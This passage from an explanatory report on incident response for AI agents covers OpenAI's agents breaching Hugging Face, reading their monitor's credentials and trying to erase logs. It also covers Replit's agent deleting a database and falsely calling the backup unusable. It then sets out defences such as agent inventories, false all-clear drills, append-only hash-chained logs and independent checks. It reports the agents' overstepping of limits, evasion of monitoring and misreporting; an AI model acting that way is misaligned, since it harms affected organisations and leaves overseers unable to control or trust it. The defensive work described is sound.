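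Until 20 July, OpenAI knew only of an attack on its own systems. That day, its staff searched files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using and found Hugging Face credentials. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident. The shared credentials alone did not prove that the incidents were connected, since several attackers can use the same leaked credential. But Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the three matches together made coincidence unlikely.

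OpenAI recognised its role because it had warned another company about stolen credentials. It might have recognised this sooner if the contact on 17 July had included an exchange of technical evidence, but OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

### 20 to 29 July: the shutdown

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods (groups of running software containers) that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made. That day they also stopped ExploitGym from running, blocked outbound network access from the research sandboxes, and removed Artifactory from that environment. They also began rebuilding the compromised cluster. This response was much broader than the one on 5 July, when they had patched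 Artifactory and reconnected the agents to it.

Stopping the model took longer. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down all workloads involving the research model's family and locking down its weights, the files that hold a trained model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family that was still handling a little traffic.

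If every workload had stopped by 23 July, OpenAI should have had nothing left to stop on 25 July. The report of 23 July may have been premature, or it may have used "workloads" in a narrower sense than the word suggests. The checkpoint found on 29 July shows that the report was at least incomplete, even though the company had been working on the shutdown with outside specialists for more than a week.

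### How long each step took

| From | To | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees the board and internet access (about 26 May) | Responders open a security incident (5 July) | About 40 days |
| A monitoring tool raises an alert (27 June) | Responders open a security incident (5 July) | 8 days |
| The same alert (27 June) | Responders begin the final shutdown of the runs (19 July) | 22 days |
| Agents first read secrets from Hugging Face (11 July) | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack (20 July) | 9 days |
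| Hugging Face discloses the attack (16 July) | OpenAI makes the same connection (20 July) | 4 days |
| A second monitoring alert (19 July, 12:03) | Responders begin stopping the runs (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI makes the connection (20 July) | Staff shut down the last known checkpoint (29 July) | 9 days |

Once OpenAI treated the events as a security incident, it acted within hours, on both 5 July and 19 July. The longest delays came earlier, when employees had seen the behaviour but nobody with authority had classed it as an incident. OpenAI has since begun writing clearer rules on escalation and on who may stop a run. Hugging Face suffered little from the four days between its disclosure and the match, because it had ended the attack on 13 July, but agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems during that time.

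All three of OpenAI's alerts (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) came on weekends, as did the worst of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has not said whether staffing affected its decisions. But agents also run on weekends, so a plan should assume that the first person alerted may be the most junior or the least informed.

### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face says the attack began on 9 July and OpenAI says 11 July, mostly because Hugging Face counts the agents' preparations on another company's systems as part of the attack. The accounts also give different times for those preparations. According to noze's summary, agents were running commands with full control of an outside server at 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI puts the first confirmed code execution there at 08:30 and full control at 11:34. Neither company has explained the difference in times.

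A more important difference concerns Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, the company's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. OpenAI says an agent modified a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, and that someone then closed the request and deleted the branch. Hugging Face may have meant that no unauthorised changes or branches remained. That would reassure anyone deciding whether the code is safe to run, but it is a weaker claim than saying none were ever made.

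Early press reports also need correcting. IANS Research's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026) says OpenAI identified its agent as the attacker on 16 July and first contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI's later, more detailed report dates the identification to 20 July and the first contact to 17 July. The dates may change again. According to SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, in early October OpenAI was still analysing about 50 petabytes of data on its agents' activity and expected the work to take months.

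### The danger of hindsight

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, goes further and calls the attack foreseeable. OpenAI seems undecided, since its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary it published the same day says they "should have".

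This chronology makes the signs look clearer than they were, because it contains only the events that turned out to matter, picked out afterwards from a vast number of agent runs. Nobody has published how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff handled in May and June that came to nothing, so there is no way to tell how much work they would have halted by stopping every run that produced one. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach also benefits from hindsight. The company had improved its monitors using the transcripts of this incident, so they would be expected to do well on it.

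Some of these decisions are harder to defend than others, even allowing for hindsight. A stray file on a package server, like those from 20 April and 8 May, would have meant little to anyone. The advice of 27 June is hard to judge without knowing the reasons for it. It may also have mattered less than it seems, because OpenAI intervened a week later and the agents were back online within two days of the repair. The restart on 7 July is the hardest to defend. Responders had already confirmed an administrator-level compromise of the server, yet OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations about a day and a half after opening the incident, without first establishing whether the agents would try again.

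## Writing agents into the recovery plan and rehearsing it

An accurate list of what was running would probably have shortened OpenAI's search for the last checkpoint of its research model. Organisations that only use agents also need such a list before anything fails. Without one, the quickest way to find out what an agent can reach is to ask the agent, which may have caused or concealed the failure.

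### The inventory

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile urges organisations to list their models, agents, access keys and datasets, along with the AI features built into other software and what those may do, according to Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, adds the tools each agent can call and the logs responders will need. His advice appears in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme of a workshop held that May. For disaster recovery, the useful facts about each agent are:

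- its owner, meaning a named person whom responders can reach at any hour
- the exact model version, so that when one agent fails, responders can find every other agent that may share the flaw
- its credentials, and what each of them really permits
- every system it can write to, including logs, backups and alert settings
- any other agents it can start, since stopping the first may leave those running
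- the longest time it runs unwatched

Credentials are the easiest item to get wrong. PocketOS would probably have listed the token its agent used to destroy the database as one for managing web domains. It would not have listed the token under the agent, because nobody had given it to the agent. An inventory therefore has to cover the credentials an agent could find as well as those it holds, and someone has to verify what each credential allows.

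The time an agent runs unwatched should be measured as the longest gap between independent checks. A manager who reads the agent's progress messages all day is not checking it independently, because the messages come from the agent.

That gap and the backup schedule together determine how much data an organisation can lose. Suppose backups are B hours apart and checks are U hours apart. In the worst case, the damage begins just before a backup and just after a check. The last clean copy is then almost B hours old, and nobody notices the damage for almost U hours, so a restore loses up to B + U hours of data. The shop in the earlier example accepted a loss of six hours and copied its database every six. Even with hourly checks, it could lose seven hours of data. Copying every four hours and checking every two would reduce the worst case to six, provided the check catches the damage and staff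 stop all changes as soon as the check fails.

### From the inventory to failure scenarios

For each agent on the list, planners can ask what it could destroy, what it could misreport, and which recovery tools depend on it. Here are possible answers for the shop, if it runs three agents.

| Agent | Could destroy | Could misreport | Recovery tools that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that updates the customer database | Customer and order records | That an update worked, or that no usable backup exists | The restore script, which it maintains |
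| Monitoring agent that summarises alerts | Very little, since it can only read | That the service is healthy | The on-call phone, which rings only for alerts the agent passes on |
| Support agent that answers customers and issues refunds | Money, through wrong refunds | That it has resolved a complaint | The complaints queue, often the first sign of bad data |

If the monitoring agent wrongly reports that all is well, nobody starts a response to anything, even though that agent would come last in a risk register that ranked agents by the damage they could do. The worst scenarios involve several agents. Suppose the coding agent corrupts some addresses, customers complain, and the support agent apologises and closes their complaints. Meanwhile, the monitoring agent correctly reports that the website is up. Everyone at the shop then has a reassuring message and no reason to look at the database.

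People tend to overlook dependent recovery tools because they don't think of a script or a wiki page as part of an agent. An agent that carries out repairs is a more obvious example, and it can make an incident worse. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then act further on it. It is sensible to limit how many repairs an agent may attempt before a person has to check.

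Even with only three agents, there are more scenarios than a small team can rehearse. The ones to rehearse first are those in which the damage is irreversible and those in which all the early evidence passes through an agent.

### One plan entry, worked through

In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks and people have to do something with the system in the meantime. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. An entry for the shop's coding agent might look like this, with illustrative thresholds.

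| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Coding agent with write access to the customer database; two hours at most between independent checks |
| Owner | Head of the database team; a named deputy on nights and weekends |
| Trigger | Any one of these: customer records fall by more than 1% in an hour with no planned deletion; an independent check fails; two customers report wrong details on one day; the agent reports a mistake of its own |
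| Stop method | The on-call engineer disables the agent's database account from an administrator account the agent cannot use, ends its session and any agents it started, pauses its scheduled jobs, and confirms that the database refuses the old credentials |
| Independent check | A read-only script that the agent cannot edit counts the records, compares recent orders with the payment company's list, and compares 300 random customers with the last clean copy |
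| Manual fallback | Staff take orders by phone, using a customer list exported every night; an engineer restores the database from written instructions stored where the agent cannot change them |
| Closing the incident | The independent check passes on the restored database, and someone other than the owner confirms it |

Under the plan, an agent's admission of error is enough to start a response, because a false admission leads only to an unnecessary check. Responders never end a response solely because the agent reports that all is well.

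The check compares 300 customers because a smaller sample could easily miss a fault that affects few records. If an agent has altered 1% of the records, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of including no altered records, and a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance. The payment company's list helps catch orders that are wrong but correctly formatted. Outside records like those Crane used to rebuild bookings make good checks because the agent has no access to them. With a nightly export of upcoming bookings kept outside Railway, the car rental firms would also have known who was arriving that Saturday.

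The owner should consider in advance what stopping the agent could disrupt. Saul notes that responders may have to choose between killing an agent partway through its work and containing it another way while other systems depend on it. For the shop's coding agent the choice is easy, because staff can repair a half-finished update from a backup. For an agent that moves money, it might be better to let the current payment finish. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to cut an agent off from one system within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. That is much easier if the agent has separate credentials for each system.

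*AIR* uses a similar format for rules that an agent applies to itself. Each rule names the tool that triggers it when used, describes in plain language what counts as an incident, and lists the steps for repairing it. *AIR* reports that agents detected more than 90% of incidents in its tests. The agent itself judges whether an incident has happened. It inspects the current state of the system first, which is better than relying on its own summary, but a plan for agents that misreport has to give that judgement to someone else.

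### What published guidance covers

The fullest guidance so far is the Coalition for Secure AI's (CoSAI) *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a four-hour exercise to help develop a playbook on how organisations cooperate during an AI security incident. CISA later joined two other US agencies, NIST and NSA, in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI. Brennen presents In-Q-Tel's guidebook. A coalition of more than 120 organisations has drafted SAFE, a scheme for reporting agent incidents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

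| Guidance | What organisations should do | Place for an agent that misreports |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | List production models with their owners and risks, assign roles, write a playbook for each type of incident, rehearse every quarter | No category; "rogue agentic AI" covers unexpected actions |
| CISA's playbook | Share information and coordinate with other organisations | Outside the definition, which covers attacks on AI systems |
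| NIST, NSA and CISA | Restrict agents, hold drills, secure the monitors, confirm containment before restarting | Only where the misreport is itself an action that undermines the operator's controls |
| In-Q-Tel | Settle who decides, how to verify an incident, and whether to watch the system or intervene | Fits the broad definition of an incident, but is not one of the nine topics |
| SAFE draft | Report certain incidents and near misses; preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials | Not on the reported list of incidents, though lack of intent is no excuse for silence |

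Most of this guidance assumes an attacker. CoSAI's example of a rogue agent is one that closes a curtain when a user says "thanks", and the titles of its six sample playbooks all describe attacks. But Brennen reports that In-Q-Tel analyzed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional. A plan that covers only attacks would not have applied to those, although the incidents predate today's agents and attacks may be less likely to become public.

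*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists "deceiver" among the roles an AI system can play in an incident. Nelson, who helped write NIST's incident response guidance, places that role outside the definition that NIST's working draft shares with CISA's playbook. His examples are AI that helps an attacker write better phishing messages and AI that runs a decoy system for a defender. In both, the AI deceives outsiders on its user's behalf, whereas Replit's agent gave false information to its own user.

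The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Replit's agent would qualify for deleting a database during a code freeze. Its false claim about the rollback probably would not qualify by itself, although that claim put the recovery at risk. The agencies also treat an action as instructed if an attacker's hidden text prompted it, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The same deletion can therefore be a control incident or a cyberattack, depending on its cause. One plan entry should cover both because nobody knows the cause in the first hour.

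Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims exposed. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, but some of the advice, such as preventing an agent from copying model weights, is of little use to an organisation that rents its agent from a vendor.

NIST may fill the gap when it updates its main incident response guidance. It plans one part on cyber incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Misreports would belong in the second part, if NIST writes it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) already lists hallucinations and reward hacking as malfunctions. Until the update is out, an organisation can use CoSAI's playbook structure, which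 runs from detection to communication, and add questions about what the agent has claimed and who has checked it. It should be more careful with CoSAI's suggestion that responders use AI to gather and summarise evidence. Attackers can target such tools, as CoSAI warns, and the model summarising the evidence may be the same one that caused the damage.

### Rehearsing a false all-clear

The simplest rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined incident and decide what they would do. In-Q-Tel's version takes an hour, and CoSAI recommends one every quarter, each with a different type of scenario. Saul wants machine learning engineers to take part, since recovery may depend on people who have never responded to an incident. The suggested scenarios rarely involve an agent giving a false report. In-Q-Tel describes one about bias in a tool that detects fake videos, and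 Meghnagi and colleagues recommend one about an attacker stealing data. Participants in NIST's workshop did ask for exercises on agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

A facilitator can turn almost any of these into a rehearsal for misreports by handing out the agent's summary first. The team reads that the update is complete and all records are intact. Twenty minutes later, they learn from a second card that three customers have received each other's parcels. The facilitator notes every decision based on the agent's claims, and who first asks for an independent check. The exercise quickly exposes practical gaps, such as nobody knowing how to disable the agent's account, but it is a poor test of whether people would doubt the agent during normal work, because everyone is expecting a trick.

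A planted fault tests that better. On a test copy of the database, the facilitator alters a few hundred records, keeps a list of the changes, and sends staff a message in the agent's usual format saying that the work succeeded. Because the facilitator writes the message, the drill doesn't require an agent to deceive anyone. Staff know that such drills happen but not when.

Some of the messages in these drills should be true. If every all-clear is false, staff can score perfectly by stopping every job, which would be ruinous in normal work. An organisation that runs twelve drills might plant faults in four of them, then count both the faults people missed and the healthy jobs they stopped. The false messages should also vary, and at least one should be that the backup is unusable, as Replit's agent reported, to test whether anyone tries the backup anyway.

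### A drill without the AI assistant

Many responders now use an AI assistant to search logs and draft commands, but they can lose it during an incident. The assistant may run on the same model as the agent under suspicion, so halting one means halting both. The provider may also have an outage, or the assistant may refuse the work, as commercial models did when Hugging Face asked them to read attack material.

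For this drill, the facilitator withdraws the assistant partway through a restore and the team carries on from the written instructions. The team lists each step that nobody can complete, and someone fixes the instructions afterwards. The team can then repeat the exercise with a prearranged substitute model, to confirm that the model runs on machines the team controls and will read hostile text. The older manuals are useful here. Nelson points out that NIST's current incident response guidance does not assume that defenders use AI.

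### What to measure

The most informative measure is the time to doubt, which is how long after a false report someone first orders an independent check. The time to stop runs from that order until the affected system rejects the agent's commands. A console that displays "stopped" is not enough evidence, as OpenAI's premature or incomplete shutdown report of 23 July suggests. The time to a verified restore ends when the independent check passes, which can be well after the restore program finishes.

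Suppose the shop runs a drill. At 10:00 the facilitator corrupts some records in the test copy and sends the false all-clear. An engineer orders a check at 10:50, and at 10:58 the database rejects the agent's credentials and staff take the database offline. The restore finishes at 12:30, but the check finds fifteen records still wrong, and the data doesn't pass until 13:20. The time to doubt was 50 minutes and the time to stop was 8. The outage lasted 142 minutes, from 10:58 to 13:20, so the shop missed its two-hour recovery time objective. If it had stopped the clock when the restore finished, it would have recorded 92 minutes and counted the objective as met.

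Meghnagi and colleagues suggest reporting to the board how many AI systems the plan covers, how completely the organisation logs them, and the average times to detect and contain each type of incident. With only a few drills a year, the longest time is more useful than the average, because averaging four response times can obscure one that was very slow.

There is little evidence on how many organisations rehearse at all. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* reports that 20% have tested an AI-specific response plan. It credits the figure to Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, but does not describe the sample alongside it, and the figure could mean different things for large banks and small firms. It also does not separate plans for attacks on AI from plans for agents that misreport, so the share that have rehearsed responding to an agent's false all-clear is probably lower.

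## Keeping records that an agent cannot alter

The facilitator of a drill keeps a list of the planted faults, which gives a true account to compare with the agent's report. In a real incident, responders have only the records that somebody arranged to keep beforehand, and the agent may have written some of those.

### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the records that would reveal them. They sort the causes into three classes:

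- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job: how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could get.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in what the agent did on the job. It may have missed an input, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good choice badly.

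The earlier agent that removed current customer records along with those more than seven years old may have done so for several reasons. Its training may have rewarded finishing over checking, which is a system factor. It may have been unclear whether "seven years old" referred to the customer's first order or the latest one, which is a contextual factor. Or the agent may have overlooked a column that marked active customers, which is a cognitive error. More than one of these can be true, since Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as the last step in a sequence that the other factors begin.

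Investigators need activity logs, system details and tool information. Activity logs hold every input and output of the model and of each scaffolding component, including the chain of thought, with timestamps and identifiers. System details cover the exact version and settings, and a log of changes to the training and the scaffolding. Tool information covers what each tool allowed, how the agent got access to it, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. People probably forget to record the earlier state most often, but investigators need it to identify which records a deletion removed.

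Ezell and colleagues also match each record to the causes it can reveal, but their matching is a little too narrow. They list user prompts as evidence of contextual factors only, but investigators also need the prompts to show that an agent overlooked an instruction in them. Keeping the complete inputs is safer, whatever the suspected cause. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes also recording approvals and handovers between agents, on the grounds that harm comes from a sequence of steps more than from any single one.

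Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report include the model version, the non-sensitive settings, a description of the tools and a redacted log. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and the sensitive documentation, and show them to investigators on request.

### Who writes each record

Here is how the records might look for the shop's coding agent.

| Record | Written by | Can the agent reach it? |
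|---|---|---|
| Transcript of prompts, tool calls and tool outputs | The scaffolding | Yes, if both run under the same account |
| Chain of thought and closing message | The model | These are the agent's own words |
| Copy of each request to the model and each reply | The model's provider | No |
| Changes to customer records | The database server | Only with administrator rights |
| Programs started and files changed | The operating system | Not if the logger runs outside the sandbox |
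| Approvals and credentials issued | The authorisation server | Only with administrator rights |
| System prompt, scaffolding code and change log | The code repository | Quite possibly, since editing code is its job |

Most organisations have only the first two unless they set up the others. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Language models made these judgements from the source code. No person rechecked this finding, but models from two vendors both reached it.

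Records that an agent cannot alter can still be wrong. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. It accepts one call at a time, and when the model sent several together, it rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The remaining record looked complete. Careful reading also misses many alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, the model that best separated altered records from clean ones detected about half of the changes.

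### Recording outside the agent's reach

The logger should run under its own account, with credentials the agent cannot get. It should write to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. The system that receives an action, such as the database, should also keep its own record of it.

Keeping logs under a separate account protects them only while agents cannot get that account's credentials. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. A logger should therefore send each entry immediately to another machine, preferably one that different people administer. Storing logs separately seems to help. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents trying to erase or alter their message logs, and says that no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

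In an account quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face said it reconstructed the attackers' actions from logs on an outside code sandbox that the agent had used. This depended partly on luck, because if the agent had wiped those logs, Hugging Face would have had to piece the attack together from its own scattered alerts.

### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another text that gives the same one. The logger computes each new fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

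h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint, H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Each fingerprint therefore depends on all the earlier entries. The logger regularly sends the latest fingerprint to storage that neither the logger nor the agent can change.

Suppose the log has three entries and the starting value is 0000. The fingerprints below are made up and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.

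| Entry | Text | Original fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:58 Agent starts cleaning up customer records | H(0000, e(1)) = 4f2a | 4f2a |
| 2 | 16:02 Agent deletes 1,900 records | H(4f2a, e(2)) = 91cd | 3b68 |
| 3 | 16:05 Agent reports success | H(91cd, e(3)) = c07e | d815 |

The logger sends the third and last entry's fingerprint, c07e, to outside storage. That night, someone changes 1,900 to 190 in the second entry. If they leave the fingerprints unchanged, anyone who recomputes the second one gets 3b68 instead of the logged 91cd. If they replace 91cd with 3b68, the third entry's fingerprint is wrong, because it should now be d815. If they replace that too, the log is consistent, and the change can be detected only by comparing the log with the c07e in outside storage.

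In that last case, the check reveals that someone rewrote the log but not which entry they changed. Sending fingerprints out more often narrows down where the change was made, because every entry up to the last matching fingerprint is intact. It also shortens the stretch at the end of the log that someone could rewrite undetected. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, also numbers its entries, so a check can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one.

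The outside copy provides most of the protection against tampering, so it matters who holds it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain but accepts that a trusted timestamping service or a public append-only log may do the same job. It also warns that if the organisation runs the append-only log itself, everyone still has to trust the organisation. That may be acceptable if the organisation only wants to know what its own agent did, but it's a bigger problem if customers or a regulator will later rely on the log.

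### What a hash chain cannot show

Every fingerprint would have matched if the second entry had read "190 records" from the start, because a hash chain detects only changes made after an entry is written. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's records and making its scaffolding write false ones. The scaffolding left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the chain verified the records from all 28. This limitation may explain why METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found about 7% of the transcripts it examined falsified in places, even though OpenAI says its logs were unaffected.

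*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that sealing a log cannot fix omissions. Suppose an agent's log shows two emails, and a person approved both. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log and its fingerprints are identical in both cases, so nobody can establish from the log alone that a person approved every email. Disproving the claim is easier, since it takes only one email that a complete list of approvals does not cover. To confirm it, investigators need a record that would have included any third email, such as the log of a mail gateway that all outgoing email has to pass through.

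Zhao's proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. Incident responders can't rely on that assumption, because an agent may claim to have made a backup that doesn't exist. Investigators should therefore compare the records in both directions. Actions that appear only in the independent record were omitted from the transcript, while actions that appear only in the transcript were either invented or were ones the independent record could not capture.

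Dai and colleagues built such a comparison. One logger recorded all traffic between the scaffolding and the model, and another recorded the programs that ran and the files that changed. In 84 runs with rules set beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about invented or changed text. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exceptions they had not planned. An organisation should expect a similar period of tuning.

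The log of model traffic was not enough by itself. In another experiment, the scaffolding reported a failed test to the model as passed and wrote the same thing in the record, so the traffic log also contained the false result. The log of programs exposed the error in all 11 runs where this happened, because it showed that the test program had exited with an error. All of these tasks took seven minutes or less, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for days. The shop could start with a much simpler check, comparing the number of deletions in the database's own log with the number in the transcript.

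### Which agent did it, and when

In an example Zhao constructed, the mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. People also use the account, so the gateway's record can't show whether the agent sent the fourth. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that systems often log an agent's actions as if they were the user's. It recommends credentials that name both the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for identifiers for each running copy of an agent, because many copies of one model can run at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that credentials should expire and that agents should be unable to pass them on. These measures don't help if an agent uses someone else's credential, as at PocketOS, because the log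 would name the wrong owner.

Agents that start other agents make attribution harder. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows one agent's call to an outside service but not the other agent that asked for it. The usual remedy is to give every log entry identifiers for the whole job, the step, and the step that started it, as in the log format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). An investigator can then trace a deletion back through each handover to the person who made the original request. *SARC* (2026) requires keeping this information for every agent, because a coordinating agent's summary of its helpers' work does not preserve it.

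Those identifiers are only as reliable as whatever writes them. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the common authorisation standard OAuth handles one handover well, but no protocol can prove which person authorised an action three or four handovers later. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) finds that handovers signed by both sides resist forgery even after someone steals the receiving side's key. Until tools like that are common, it makes sense to limit how many handovers an agent can set off and to have the platform that launches the agents record each one.

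Inaccurate clocks can also make events appear in the wrong order. In another of Zhao's examples, the authorisation server logs a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the agent logs the email at 10:02:14. If the server's clock were four seconds slow, the approval would have come after the email. Systems should synchronise their clocks to the same source and log in UTC, and related records should share an identifier so that investigators can match them without relying on time alone. METR had to reconstruct the times of messages between OpenAI's agents and warns that those times may be slightly off.

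Standards are only beginning to cover this. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records for agents. Zhao points out that these records must include the action an agent requested but need not include details such as an email's recipient. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for some products. The Act does not specify which records would settle a dispute or who should write them. Two more detailed logging standards, one international and one European, were still unfinished in September 2026.

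### How long to keep the records

Full logs are expensive to store and often contain personal data. Dai and colleagues' independent log needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but it actually took up 2.78 times their size, mostly because two of the agents rewrote their whole record at every step and the logger kept each version.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs more investigation. The default would be longer for riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or using someone's account to make purchases. They base the proposal on Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies.

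Keeping logs for 30 days is short for a concealed failure, because extending the period helps only if someone notices the problem before the logs are deleted. OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet by 26 May, and responders began shutting the runs down on 19 July, 54 days later. By then, a 30-day log would have lost the records of that first access. The default retention period should be longer than the longest time a failure could plausibly go unnoticed, at least for agents that can do irreversible damage.

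Some parts of a log can be erased sooner. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps a record of each decision and its outcome. The chain can still be verified because its fingerprints cover only a hash of the contents. Erasure protects long texts better than short ones. Anyone could recover an erased phone number by hashing every possible number until one matches, unless the logger mixed in a secret value before hashing.

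Some approved customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic does not store their data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies. The customer can still keep its own logs, but it loses an independent copy to check them against. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, which the people running the agents could not have altered, and all of them matched their own log exactly. A hospital or law firm may reasonably give up that copy for privacy, provided it keeps its own log somewhere the agent cannot reach. The recovery plan should also name who can suspend routine deletion, both inside the organisation and at each provider, because logs keep expiring while people decide whether they have an incident.

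## Detecting failures that an agent hides or misreports

Secure logs are useful only if someone has a reason to read them, and ordinary monitoring may never reveal one. Suppose the shop's coding agent converts 20,000 customer addresses to a new format and attaches 200 of them to the wrong customers. The database accepts every change because each address is valid. The error rate stays at zero, the job finishes on time and the agent reports success, so the shop doesn't discover the problem until a parcel goes to the wrong house.

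In *A Survey on AgentOps*, a review of research on running and maintaining agents, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace part of this problem to how people define a failure. One earlier definition calls a step anomalous if correcting it would turn a failed run into a successful one, so a run that counts as a success cannot contain an anomalous step. Wang and colleagues find this too narrow because an agent can complete a task and still give a wrong answer. They argue that conventional services mainly need monitoring while they run, but that people must also examine an agent's instructions beforehand and its result afterwards.

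Ordinary monitoring catches agents that use systems in unusual ways. A port sweep triggered the 27 June alert, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the 19 July trigger as "unusual identity-related API call activity". But an agent that writes wrong addresses, or fills an app with invented data as Replit's did, produces no such signal.

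### Checking the system itself

An independent check flags any difference between an agent's claim and the actual state of the system. If the agent claims that a backup works, the check restores the backup to a spare machine. If the agent claims to have deleted only old records, a script counts the recent ones. The check doesn't depend on why the claim is false, so it works equally well whether the agent lied, hallucinated or never received an error message.

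The main weakness of checking for hidden failures is that somebody has to think of the right thing to check. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, and Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, believed this too, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. One attempt to load an outside website from those machines would have exposed the mistake. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet beforehand as one of the measures that could have helped.

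A check may also cover less than it seems to. Each rule in *AIR* runs only after the agent uses the tool named in the rule, so it misses damage done through any other tool.

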